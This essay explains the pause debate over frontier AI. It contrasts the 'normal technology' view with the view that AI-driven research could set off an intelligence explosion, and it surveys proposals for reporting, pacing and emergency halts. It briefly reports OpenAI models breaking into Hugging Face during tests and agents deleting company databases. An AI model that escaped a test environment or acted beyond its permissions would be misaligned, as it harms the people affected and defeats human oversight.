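# Is AI a normal technology or a fast self-improvement risk? The two judgments behind the pause debate

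## What the two judgments are and how they came to divide the pause debate

A frontier model is an AI system at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. Since 2023, researchers, companies and governments have argued about whether to pause the development of such models, either for a set time or until certain conditions are met. Supporters want time to make the systems safe and to prepare society for them. Opponents argue that a pause would achieve little, give the lead to less careful developers, or delay large benefits in medicine and economic growth.

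The two camps often want much the same things. In 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing among people who all thought AI was dangerous, yet they disagreed about what a pause was and whether it would help. Astral Codex Ten's summary of the debate, *Pause For Thought*, quotes one participant, David Manheim, who concluded that "the vast majority of the differences in positions is predictive", with little of it due to values. The most important prediction for them was whether alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, would be easy or hard. By late 2026, it had become at least as important to predict how the speed of AI progress would change once AI did the research.

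One answer, the normal-technology view, is that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, whose effects spread over decades and which people can control by familiar means. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor named the view in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" for technologies as important as electricity and the internet, and the future they describe includes AI far more advanced than that of 2025. They expect it to take a long time to turn new methods into working products, and longer still for diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy as people and organisations adopt it and adapt to it. They reject "fast takeoff" scenarios, in which capability rises sharply within a short time, and they expect people to stay in charge and to spend a growing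 part of their work controlling AI. They present this as the median outcome and admit that they cannot be certain of it.

The fast-feedback view is that AI doing AI research could soon make AI progress much faster, and produce systems far beyond human ability within months or a few years. Unlike a better dynamo, a better AI model may be able to help design its successor. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is among those who think this process has started. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of that year, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. People who hold this view don't necessarily expect disaster. Amodei, for example, also thinks AI could cure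 most major diseases within five to ten years.

Both judgments are claims about speed and control, and neither is itself a policy. Amodei fears fast feedback, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Narayanan saw no sign in Anthropic's published figures that superintelligence was close, yet he suggested in September 2026 that regulating a closed loop of AI building AI would be better than limiting computing power. The 2025 essay does add a prescription to its forecast, arguing that drastic intervention is unnecessary and would do harm, but a reader can accept the forecast without accepting the prescription.

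### How a frontier model improves

Developers make a model by training it. They run it over enormous quantities of data and practice tasks, and a program adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs improve. The amount of calculation this takes is the training compute, and a company can raise it by buying more chips, buying faster ones or running them for longer. Better methods help as well. Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods that yields the same capability from less computing power. The product of the two is effective compute:

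*effective compute = training compute × gain from better algorithms*

If a company triples its training compute in a year, and its researchers also find methods that reach any given capability with half the computing power, its effective compute rises sixfold. Improvements in method also multiply one another, so two independent tricks that each halve the computing power needed will together cut it to a quarter. A passage on Anthropic that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog in November 2026 calls such tricks "compute multipliers" and predicts that Claude will come to discover them "entirely by itself" (Willison 2026).

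Until recently, people found nearly all of these methods. A researcher has an idea, an engineer turns it into code, and the team tests it by training models, usually small ones, with and without the change. The computing power used for these tests is called experiment compute. Chips that are running experiments cannot train the final model or serve customers at the same time, so every company has to ration them. Algorithmic progress needs both labour and experiment compute, and AI can supply labour much more readily than chips. Much of the theoretical dispute is about how far plentiful labour can make up for scarce chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, therefore includes the division of compute among its three proposed public measures. The other two are the share of research that AI performs and how well people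 oversee the AI agents that perform it.

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark described the state of this work at one company in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026. They divide it into engineering (writing code, building infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). One round of the work, with AI's part in it at that time, looks roughly like this:

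| Step | What it uses | AI's part at Anthropic, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an idea to try | Researchers' judgement | Small: models propose some experiments, people set the direction |
| Write the code for a trial | Engineers' time | Large: Claude writes most of the code, people direct and review |
| Run the trial, adjust, repeat | Experiment compute | Large, though every run still needs chips |
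| Decide whether to trust the result | Researchers' judgement | Small |
| Train the final model | Training compute | Partial: Claude diagnoses and fixes faults |
| Put the new model to work on the next round | Computing power to run it | The loop closes here |

The last step leads back to the first, which gives the fast-feedback view its name. The strength of this feedback depends on how many steps a new model can take over and how long the remaining steps delay the rest. A company could have AI write all its code and gain less than it hoped, because its staff cannot check the code as fast as the AI writes it. Anthropic reported that human code review had already become a bottleneck.

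### Assistance, automation, self-improvement and explosion

In AI-assisted research, a person sets the task, the model does some of the work, and the person checks the answer. The usual measure of the benefit is uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies what a researcher or research organisation gets done in a given time. An uplift of two for one programmer may not mean an uplift of two for the company, because the programmer may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

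AI automates a piece of the work when it does that piece from start to finish without a person in the middle. Automation can be partial, so a company may automate the job of making a training program run faster and leave the choice of what to train entirely to people. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported Anthropic's estimate of how far this had gone by September 2026. "Leads" means less than "does alone", and Anthropic's chart put the highest level of automation, which Narayanan takes to mean full autonomy on a task, at zero.

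Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system designs and builds a more capable successor, which then does the same. If the successor writes better poetry but is no better at AI research, the recursion stops after one step. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet", and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, stated in September that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening. Amodei, however, wrote, also in September, that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry. He was using the term more loosely, to mean that AI was doing a growing share of the work of building its successors. By November he was using "full recursive self-improvement" for the process defined above. People who disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun may therefore agree on the facts and differ only in how they use the term.

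An intelligence explosion is a period in which such improvement keeps accelerating, so that many years of progress at the old rate happen in a short time. Recursion alone does not guarantee one. Suppose each model builds a successor that is better by the same margin, and the first round takes twelve months. If each later round takes half as long as the one before, the rounds last twelve months, six, three and so on, and any number of them fits into two years. This is an explosion, at least until some physical limit intervenes. If each round instead takes 50% longer than the one before, because the easy improvements have gone or chips are short, the rounds last twelve months, eighteen, then twenty-seven, and progress slows even though no human takes part.

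Narayanan thinks people assume too readily that each of these stages leads to the next. He treats "faster progress" as a separate stage, which automation may fail to reach. He points to ordinary software engineering, where many teams now let AI write nearly all their code. He observes that they ship products moderately faster, and that the gain to users remains unclear. Anthropic, drawing on the experience of its own staff, argues that progress can compound even if Claude never acquires a good researcher's judgement, because each person can direct far more work once Claude does the rest. The software example is evidence against the idea that automated coding would cause an explosion by itself. It is weaker evidence against Anthropic's milder claim, because an AI company immediately uses each new model to help develop the next, while an ordinary software company's products go to customers.

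The two sides also agree on more than their labels suggest. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that the normal-technology framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as the example. He still denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

### The policies in dispute

The word "pause" covers several proposals, which Astral Codex Ten sorted in 2023. In the simplest, every company stops for a fixed period, such as six months. In a "surgical" pause, the leading developers continue until they are close to building dangerous AI, then stop for about as long as their lead over less careful rivals allows. A regulatory pause lasts until governments have set up an agency to examine new models, and a total stop has no planned end. The surgical version depends most on how fast AI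 improves, because somebody has to recognise that dangerous AI is close before it is built, which is reasonable to expect if the approach takes decades but much harder if it takes months.

Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development, or limiting each step, without stopping it. Amodei says it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The aim is to give companies time to make each model safe and outside evaluators time to confirm that it is safe.

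Continued competition means letting companies and countries develop frontier models as fast as they choose, with or without ordinary regulation. That regulation can be quite strict. For example, a government may punish a company for selling a harmful product and still let it train its next model whenever it likes.

Resilience is society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Repairing software flaws before attackers can use them is an example. Narayanan and Kapoor made resilience their main answer to catastrophic risk in 2025, and *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) called it the most neglected of society's defences. Building resilience does not restrict AI development, so a government can pursue it alongside a pause, pacing or open competition. The disagreement is over whether resilience would be enough.

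### From the open letter to September 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, but later that year West looked for someone to defend a simple six-month pause and found no one. According to Astral Codex Ten, the letter was a compromise between signatories who each preferred a different position. Critics objected that chips would keep improving during the pause, so AI progress would jump when training resumed. Amodei later objected that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers, and compared slowing down to study them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

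Narayanan and Kapoor's essay followed on 15 April 2025. That month another group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, and readers soon compared the two. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) has a section on why a middle ground between them is hard to find.

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published Favaro and Clark's essay, with a statement that the company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing the week before, and that some observers suspected hype.

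*5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged in July that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during the company's tests. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) covers OpenAI's full account, which the company published on 26 August.

Less than two weeks later, on 8 September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on X. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that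 Coxon was correct (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

Amodei published his call to slow down on 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all voiced agreement. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) traces these events and argues that the executives' motives may be selfish and the danger may still be real. In a speech to the United Nations General Assembly later that month, President Trump proposed a new name for the technology and said of the contest over it, "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins" (quoted in Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*).

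## The case that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal technology" to describe today's AI, to predict how it will develop in the foreseeable future, and to recommend that people treat it as a tool they can and should control. The word "normal" has caused them trouble, and in their September 2025 guide to the essay they explained that a normal technology can still surprise everyone, as cars and social media did. Few observers, for example, foresaw the spread of AI companions or the delusions that flattering chatbots feed in some users. They wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title, except that readers might have missed the contrast with views of AI as something exceptional.

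They reduce their theory to the claim that a long causal chain connects gains in AI capability to effects on society, and that both benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI. Individuals, companies and governments therefore get many chances to intervene. They call this a very weak claim, and many readers find it close to a tautology. Their claim that the effects will take decades is much stronger, and it rests on their account of what has to happen before a laboratory result changes the economy.

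### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

The account comes from research on how earlier innovations spread. Invention is the development of new methods, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision of a person or company to use a product, and adaptation is the change in jobs, companies and laws that lets people use it well. Adaptation takes longest, according to a discussion of the framework that the publisher O'Reilly put out, because whole industries have to change and sometimes the law does too. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan gave each stage an example, a yardstick and a set of brakes:

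| Stage | Example | Yardstick | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests of ability) | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of uplift | The last steps to a working product; poor reliability |
| Adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | The time people need to learn; safety |
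| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

A high benchmark score is evidence only of progress in invention. A model can pass the bar exam, but as Narayanan points out, lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions.

Narayanan's team at Princeton has tried to measure the reliability of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. An agent that scores 70% on a test may succeed every time on 70% of the tasks, in which case a company can give it those tasks. Or it may fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, which makes it nearly useless for unattended work. None of the agent benchmarks the team examined distinguished the two cases. The team then measured reliability separately, on models that three leading companies had released over about two years. In a keynote at the International Conference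 on Machine Learning in July 2026, Narayanan reported that accuracy had risen sharply while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

Slow adoption also holds back innovation. In Narayanan's view, AI has learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, which is possible only where people already trust it enough to use it. Self-driving cars took decades to develop for this reason.

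The main historical example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, so the owner had to arrange the machines around the shafts. The first owners to electrify typically replaced the engine with a big electric motor, kept everything else, and gained little. But electric motors can be small enough for each machine to have its own. Once owners understood this, they could lay out the factory in the order of the work, as a production line, and most of the gain came from that. They also had to reorganise the work and hire and train people differently, which each industry learned to do only by experiment. The whole process took about forty years, even though the dynamo had worked from the start.

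The gains from steam power were also slow to arrive. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that they came only after 1830, some six decades after James Watt patented his improved engine. At first the industries that used steam were too small a share of the economy to have much effect on it, and the full gains came only after workers moved into factories. These cases are good evidence that reorganisation takes time, but weaker evidence of how long it will take with AI, since a company can rewrite its software and procedures faster than it can rebuild a factory, and AI can help with the rewriting.

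Critics also object that AI's gradual effects so far do not show that later effects will be gradual. Their usual example is chess. For years after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a strong player working with a computer could beat a computer alone. Then the programs improved until the human added nothing, which no one could have predicted by extrapolating from those earlier years.

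Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they do not try to forecast beyond the world they describe. They argue that someone at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about industrial society but could not have predicted electricity or computers. They thereby concede the objection for the distant future, but do not say how distant that is. They also argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. In 2025 they held that this was true even of self-improving AI. Whether they are right about this depends on how much a more intelligent system could achieve.

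### Intelligence, power and the work left to people

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the quantity to worry about is power, the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. The usual argument about superintelligence ranks all minds on one scale, with mice near the bottom, humans higher up and future machines far above. They call superintelligence in this sense incoherent because they do not think intelligence is a single quantity by which such different minds can be ranked. Human power, by contrast, has grown enormously since ancient times with almost no change in human biology. Narayanan said in his keynote that we would look superintelligent to a visitor from the ancient past because of our knowledge and tools. He sees AI as another such tool, so improving it makes people more capable as well. He therefore compares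 AI acting alone with people using AI.

People lose that comparison when they are limited by computation, as in chess. In his slides, Narayanan contrasts chess with writing, where the limits are intrinsic to the task, and with medical research, where the limit is missing knowledge. He argues that most tasks are not like chess. Another of his examples is weather forecasting. No intelligence could predict the weather precisely a year ahead, because the atmosphere is chaotic and tiny measurement errors grow until the forecast is useless. He thinks a surprising number of tasks have inherent limits like this, and that people are already close to them.

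The charge of incoherence supports their case less than the claim about chess does. A system that outdid the best people at research, hacking and planning would be dangerous even if nobody could place it on a scale with mice. The claim about chess can be tested, and mathematics has so far been more like chess than many people expected. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) cites two results from that year: AI produced a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, and a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. But mathematicians don't need patients, factories or permits, so mathematics may be a poor guide to how AI will do in medicine or management.

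Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities may rise indefinitely, but they deny that this automatically gives AI power, because people decide which systems get access to money, machines and important decisions. Narayanan thinks a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people is dystopian, no matter how well aligned the systems are. He says that treating that future as inevitable and hoping alignment will make it safe means being "against safety".

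They expect human work to move towards specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control. They compare this to the work of a crane operator, who controls the lifting but doesn't do it. This shift has gone furthest in software engineering. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide the job into deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering something for which the team is accountable. AI reduces the work in the second part. A study they cite of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub found that AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. This roughly fits Narayanan's estimate that execution was about a third of the work. Even if AI reduced that third to nothing, the same people could deliver at most one and a half times as much.

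Narayanan and Kapoor do not think better models will displace the other layers. Once a company can delegate a decision to AI, its competitors can too, so the company gains an edge only from the decisions that still need people. Accountability is partly a choice, because laws and professional norms can require a responsible person even where AI could do the checking. Some critics reply that companies will drop human supervisors to save money. Narayanan and Kapoor think the known cases, such as poorly supervised agents that deleted companies' databases, made news because they were unusual. But they admit that nobody has good data on whether careless use in high-stakes work is increasing, a gap they call one of the most critical.

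### From delegated tasks to automated research

In September 2026, after Anthropic published its automation chart, Narayanan wrote a short note about research inside AI companies. The note lists six terms with a "not equal" sign between each one and the next: task delegation, task automation, process automation, faster progress, recursive self-improvement, intelligence explosion.

Delegating a task to AI does not automate it when people have to discard or rewrite the result. In logs that open-source programmers volunteered, only 44% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the programmers' saved work. Narayanan and Kapoor, who cite the figure in their software essay, caution that the volunteers may be unrepresentative.

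A process still needs people even when AI can do every task in it. Narayanan expects people to hand AI anything they understand well enough to specify as a task. People will be left with what he calls interstitial tasks, which are hard to formalise but still essential. In an AI laboratory, that might mean noticing that two teams' results conflict, or realising that a dull experiment matters to somebody else's project. He predicts that even complete automation of tasks will cause no sudden break in most cognitive jobs, because this human bottleneck will remain. He welcomes the bottleneck because it also keeps people in control.

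How much the bottleneck slows research depends on its size, which he does not estimate. If the tasks left to people take up a third of researchers' time, automating all the rest makes the work at most three times as fast. If they take up a twentieth, the limit is twenty times. A laboratory could therefore keep people in essential roles and still move far faster than it does now. The software figures do not establish the limit for AI research, where AI may be able to take over a larger or smaller share of the work.

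### Why more research may not mean more progress

Even fully automated research might produce a great deal of research but little progress. Scientists published roughly 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900, yet the available measures suggest that scientific progress has been constant or slowing. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the production-progress paradox in *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025). In one of the surveys they cite, Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s. The scientists rated the later discoveries about as important as the earlier ones, although funding and the number of researchers had grown vastly. Matt Clancy found that 90% of the discoveries honoured in 1970 were less than twenty years old, compared with 50% in 2015. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that each of these measures has flaws.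 For instance, a popular index of how "disruptive" papers are rates AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as not disruptive.

They suspect that the growing number of papers is itself a cause of the slowdown. Scientists can read only so many papers, and when there are too many they fall back on the famous ones, so a new idea is less likely to be noticed. Universities also reward the number of papers, which discourages risky work. Using AI to write more papers is then like adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth. AI can also keep a wrong theory in use by improving its predictions. Ancient astronomers kept the Earth-centred model accurate by adding small circles (epicycles) to the paths of the planets, and better predictions alone would never have led anyone to put the Sun at the centre.

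Some later evidence fits their worry. *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* describes work by Evans and co-authors, who found that scientists who use AI publish more, are cited more and are promoted sooner, while research done with AI concentrates on fewer topics. These are correlations, so AI may not be the cause. Narayanan sees the same danger for AI companies, whose researchers consult the same or similar models and may converge on the same ideas. He thinks it is too early to tell whether this is hurting them.

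The argument applies only partly to an AI company. One reader objected that the 2025 essay was about AI much like the language models of July 2025, while the forecasts it set out to answer concerned far more capable systems. An AI company also has better measures of progress than a university. It can test whether a new training method gives a better model for the same computing power, and it has no reason to reward papers that lead nowhere. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves contrast science with engineering, where tests and customers expose mistakes and companies lose money if they ignore them.

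They also doubt the most common explanation of the slowdown, that scientists have already made the easy discoveries. They argue that new tools keep opening new fields, so there are always more easy discoveries to make. If they are right, and the trouble lies in how people organise science, a company with thousands of AI researchers might avoid it by organising them better. A real shortage of easy discoveries would be much harder to avoid, so on this point their diagnosis favours the fast-feedback view.

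### What self-improvement would leave unsolved

Narayanan takes recursive self-improvement seriously and says companies can achieve it in the laboratory, but he thinks the term is too loose. At one extreme, a model might propose many small changes to its own design or training data while a program tests them and keeps those that work. He calls this "glorified hyperparameter search", a reference to the long-established practice of having a computer try different training settings. At the other extreme, AI would replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people around the world whose ideas contribute to AI.

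In July, Narayanan expected self-improvement to help most with qualities that a machine can check, such as speed and efficiency. He argued that creativity was different because nobody knows how to test for it, and that language models seemed nowhere close to the great scientific insights that connect distant fields. The proofs of the following months weaken that judgement, although proofs are also something a machine can check. In his September note, he granted that AI might soon overcome its limits in creativity and judgement, and he based his case on other grounds.

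The most important of these is that bottlenecks outside the laboratory would remain. He distinguishes self-improving AI from humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence, and holds that none of them guarantees any other. The hard part of developing a cancer treatment, for example, is the clinical trials, which often need thousands of patients and take ten to fifteen years. Even the superintelligence that people expect to cure cancer could not replace these trials with calculation.

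This is a good answer to anyone who promises a cure for cancer soon after the first self-improving model, but a weaker one to the fear of an intelligence explosion. Slow clinical trials would not slow the improvement of AI itself, because testing a new training method takes chips and days or weeks, but no patients. The main limits on the speed of AI research are the companies' own chips and experiments. Some harms also bypass slow institutions, since an attacker can break into a computer network without waiting for a regulator's approval.

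Narayanan's position on control became more qualified between 2025 and 2026. In the 2025 guide, he and Kapoor extended their framework to self-improving AI. By July 2026 he was making an exception for a discontinuity caused by self-improvement, and in September he wrote that "full" self-improvement is where the balance of agency between people and AI can break. He argued that people do not have to approve every task if the process has enough points where they can see what is happening and intervene. A closed self-improvement loop might have no such points. He and many supporters of the fast-feedback view fear the same event, but they disagree about how likely it is and how much would follow from it.

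Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, takes a related position in *Lossy self-improvement*. Lambert agrees that self-improvement is real and that AI tools are abruptly changing engineering and research jobs, but denies that this leads to a fast takeoff.

The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) goes further than either. Two days after Coxon's resignation, he wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible. If one is possible, he argued, it is many key innovations away, and making language models bigger will not be nearly enough. He dismissed the reply that the models will find the innovations themselves as a "rhetorical crutch" that futurists have used since the 1960s.

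Narayanan's obstacles are mostly outside the laboratory, while Newport's are inside it, so either could be right without the other. If a company found the missing innovations tomorrow, Newport's argument would fail, but clinical trials would take as long as before. Newport's argument is also less developed. He doesn't name the missing innovations, and the age of an idea is not evidence against it. Nor does he explain why systems that can solve famous problems in mathematics could not help to find better methods for AI. He is still critical of the AI companies, and blames their belief in superintelligence for reckless experiments like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. He expects more "cyber mayhem" and wants outside intervention to stop it.

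### Right about direction, wrong about speed?

Williams is broadly sympathetic to sceptics like Narayanan, whom he calls "responsible" because they accept that AI is advancing rapidly, but he thinks they prove less than they suppose. In his view, the best sceptical arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and social change more gradual than the sceptics' opponents predict. He thinks these arguments give no reason to doubt that AI is heading in the predicted direction.

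Williams adds that the other side has forecast AI capabilities better than many of its critics. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate prediction, gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved this in July 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, published a scenario in 2021 of how AI would develop up to 2026, and it has held up surprisingly well. Williams concludes that, because none of the sceptical arguments is decisive, sceptics must accept that their opponents may be right, and societies should give that possibility a lot of weight in their decisions.

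Narayanan and Kapoor had already discussed Kokotajlo's scenario in their 2025 guide. They agreed that its technical predictions were "eerily accurate", but wrote that its predictions about society were on the whole wrong even in direction, which Kokotajlo conceded in a podcast with one of them. They also noted that many people had wrongly predicted that AI would soon be used to manipulate elections. They think capabilities are easier to forecast than social change, so success in forecasting capabilities gives little reason to trust a forecaster's predictions about society.

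This is a reasonable reply about the transformation of society, but it does not address the predictions about automated research and superintelligence, which concern capability. On capability, Narayanan has already conceded part of the predicted direction by calling self-improvement achievable. He would also dispute that speed is secondary, since institutions with decades to adapt can absorb changes that would overwhelm them in two years.

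## The case that AI research will speed itself up

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, described in 1965 how machines might improve themselves. His essay, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one than people can, and that one could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, in which human intelligence would fall far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

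Good's argument leaves out most of what people now disagree about. He did not show that each improvement would arrive sooner than the one before, which an intelligence explosion requires. He wrote as if intelligence were all a designer needs, although AI researchers also need chips, data and time to run experiments. He started from a machine that already outperforms everyone at every intellectual task, so his argument doesn't cover what a more limited machine might set off. He also gave only half a sentence to the machine's docility, which a whole field of research now works on.

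In the modern version of the argument, the first machine only has to be good at AI research and can be poor at most other things.

### From one automated researcher to millions

Suppose a company trains a model that does AI research as well as a good human researcher. It takes decades to raise and educate another human researcher, but the company can copy the model as often as its chips allow. The copies work day and night, and each can read and write faster than a person. The company has them look for better algorithms. Some of those they find reduce the computing power needed to run a model, so the same chips can run more copies. Others produce a more capable model from the same training compute, so each copy is a better researcher. Either way, the company can do more research, which it uses to find the next improvement.

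The company in this story buys no new chips, so Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call it a software-driven intelligence explosion. They focus on software because a company can put a better model to work on research almost at once, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. They acknowledge that earlier technologies also had feedback loops, such as better chips running better chip-design tools. But people still did most of the designing, so better tools sped up only part of the work. As AI takes over more of AI research, each improvement speeds up a larger share of the work that produces the next one.

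Chan and colleagues estimate how many automated researchers one company could run. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By their figures, the chips that OpenAI uses to run its models can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. On a test made up of AI research tasks, models generated an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which they take as one researcher's working day. The division is then simple:

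*10,000,000,000,000 tokens a day ÷ 500,000 tokens per researcher-day = 20,000,000 researchers*

They allow for a tenfold error either way, which gives a range of two million to 200 million. The frontier companies now employ thousands.

A company can also run fewer copies that each work faster. If a model writes 100 tokens a second without stopping, one copy does about seventeen researcher-days of work every day, so a little under 1.2 million copies could do the work of the 20 million researchers.

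The estimate generously assumes that OpenAI would take all these chips away from its customers, and that an expert-level model would need no more computing power than today's models, although it might have to think much longer about each problem. It also leaves out the chips the copies would need for their experiments. Even if these corrections reduced the figure a hundredfold, 200,000 researchers would remain, many times the current staff. But their progress would not be proportional to their number, because many would duplicate one another's work or wait for someone else's result.

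The automated workforce would also keep growing. The price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, and Chan and colleagues attribute a large part of this to better software. If software accounted for the whole fall and the trend continued, the same chips would run a hundred times as many automated researchers after about two years at the slowest rate, or eight months at the fastest. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

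Four things could slow the loop down. Easy discoveries run out, so each further gain takes more work. Experiments need chips, and training needs data. Some research tasks may be hard to automate. Other steps take a long time however clever the researchers are; a single large training run can last three months or more. Chan and colleagues think the loop could overcome all four, but they have much better evidence on the first than on the others. From past rates of progress, they calculate that the pace could rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, if returns to research stayed as high as they have been and no other bottleneck appeared. They call the evidence on computing power mixed. They have no data on which tasks will be hard to automate, and no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow the loop. They also think the productivity gains from automation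 are not yet large enough for an explosion to start, though newer systems are probably approaching that level.

### What the September 2026 paper asks of governments

The 22 authors published their paper on 28 September. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. All wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*. Pachocki and Clark have seen evidence inside their companies that outsiders have not, which is a reason to examine the argument. But their companies also gain when investors believe AI is about to become far more powerful, so their signatures alone are not enough to establish it.

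Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion by speed alone, as AI-driven progress that fits years of advances into months or less. The definition would cover such progress even if people still approved every decision, but not a superintelligence that arrived after decades of steady work. They admit that they do not know how to turn it into a precise test. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *Quickly, There's No Time* that self-improvement will have no fixed starting point, although there may be a point after which it has clearly begun.

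Companies use their newest systems internally before anyone else sees them, so they could automate most of their research without the public or the government knowing. Chan and colleagues therefore first want governments to consider requiring standard reports on how much of the research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving, and how each company divides its spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. The reports would also cover who oversees these systems and what has gone wrong with them. Governments could go further and place independent auditors inside the companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has inspectors at nuclear plants.

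The second request is for ways to control the pace. A government might let a company continue only if it had adequate safeguards, or limit how much capability could rise in a given period. It might agree with data centre operators on how to halt particular research jobs in an emergency, and require companies to run some automated research on networks with no outside connection. Chan and colleagues also want tools to check that companies and countries keep any agreement they make. They warn that such powers are open to abuse, for example by a government that slows every company except its favourite.

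Finally, they ask governments to prepare for the consequences with emergency plans, medical defences against AI-designed diseases, and legal limits on how governments themselves use AI. They do not call for an immediate pause. They mainly want governments to have all these measures ready before an explosion, because progress during one would be too fast for ordinary policymaking.

### The future Anthropic thinks likeliest

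*When AI builds itself*, which Clark had also co-written for Anthropic in June, describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls. The rising curves may flatten, more chips and data may be unable to produce a great researcher's judgement, or electricity and chips may run short. Even then, Anthropic expects large changes as existing models spread. In the first weeks of a project to find software flaws, one Claude model found more than ten thousand serious ones, more than people could promptly repair.

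In the second future, AI does most of the work of developing AI, while people choose the direction and judge the results. A company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. In the third, AI systems design their own successors, and the pace depends only on computing power and how quickly the systems find more efficient algorithms. People would mainly check what an expanding "virtual lab" was doing.

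Anthropic thinks the first future, a stall, is unlikely because every ability it can measure has so far followed the same curve. This is thin evidence, since progress could follow that curve right up until it stalls. Anthropic writes that the evidence suggests "we're likely heading into" the second future. It calls the third plausible but gives no odds.

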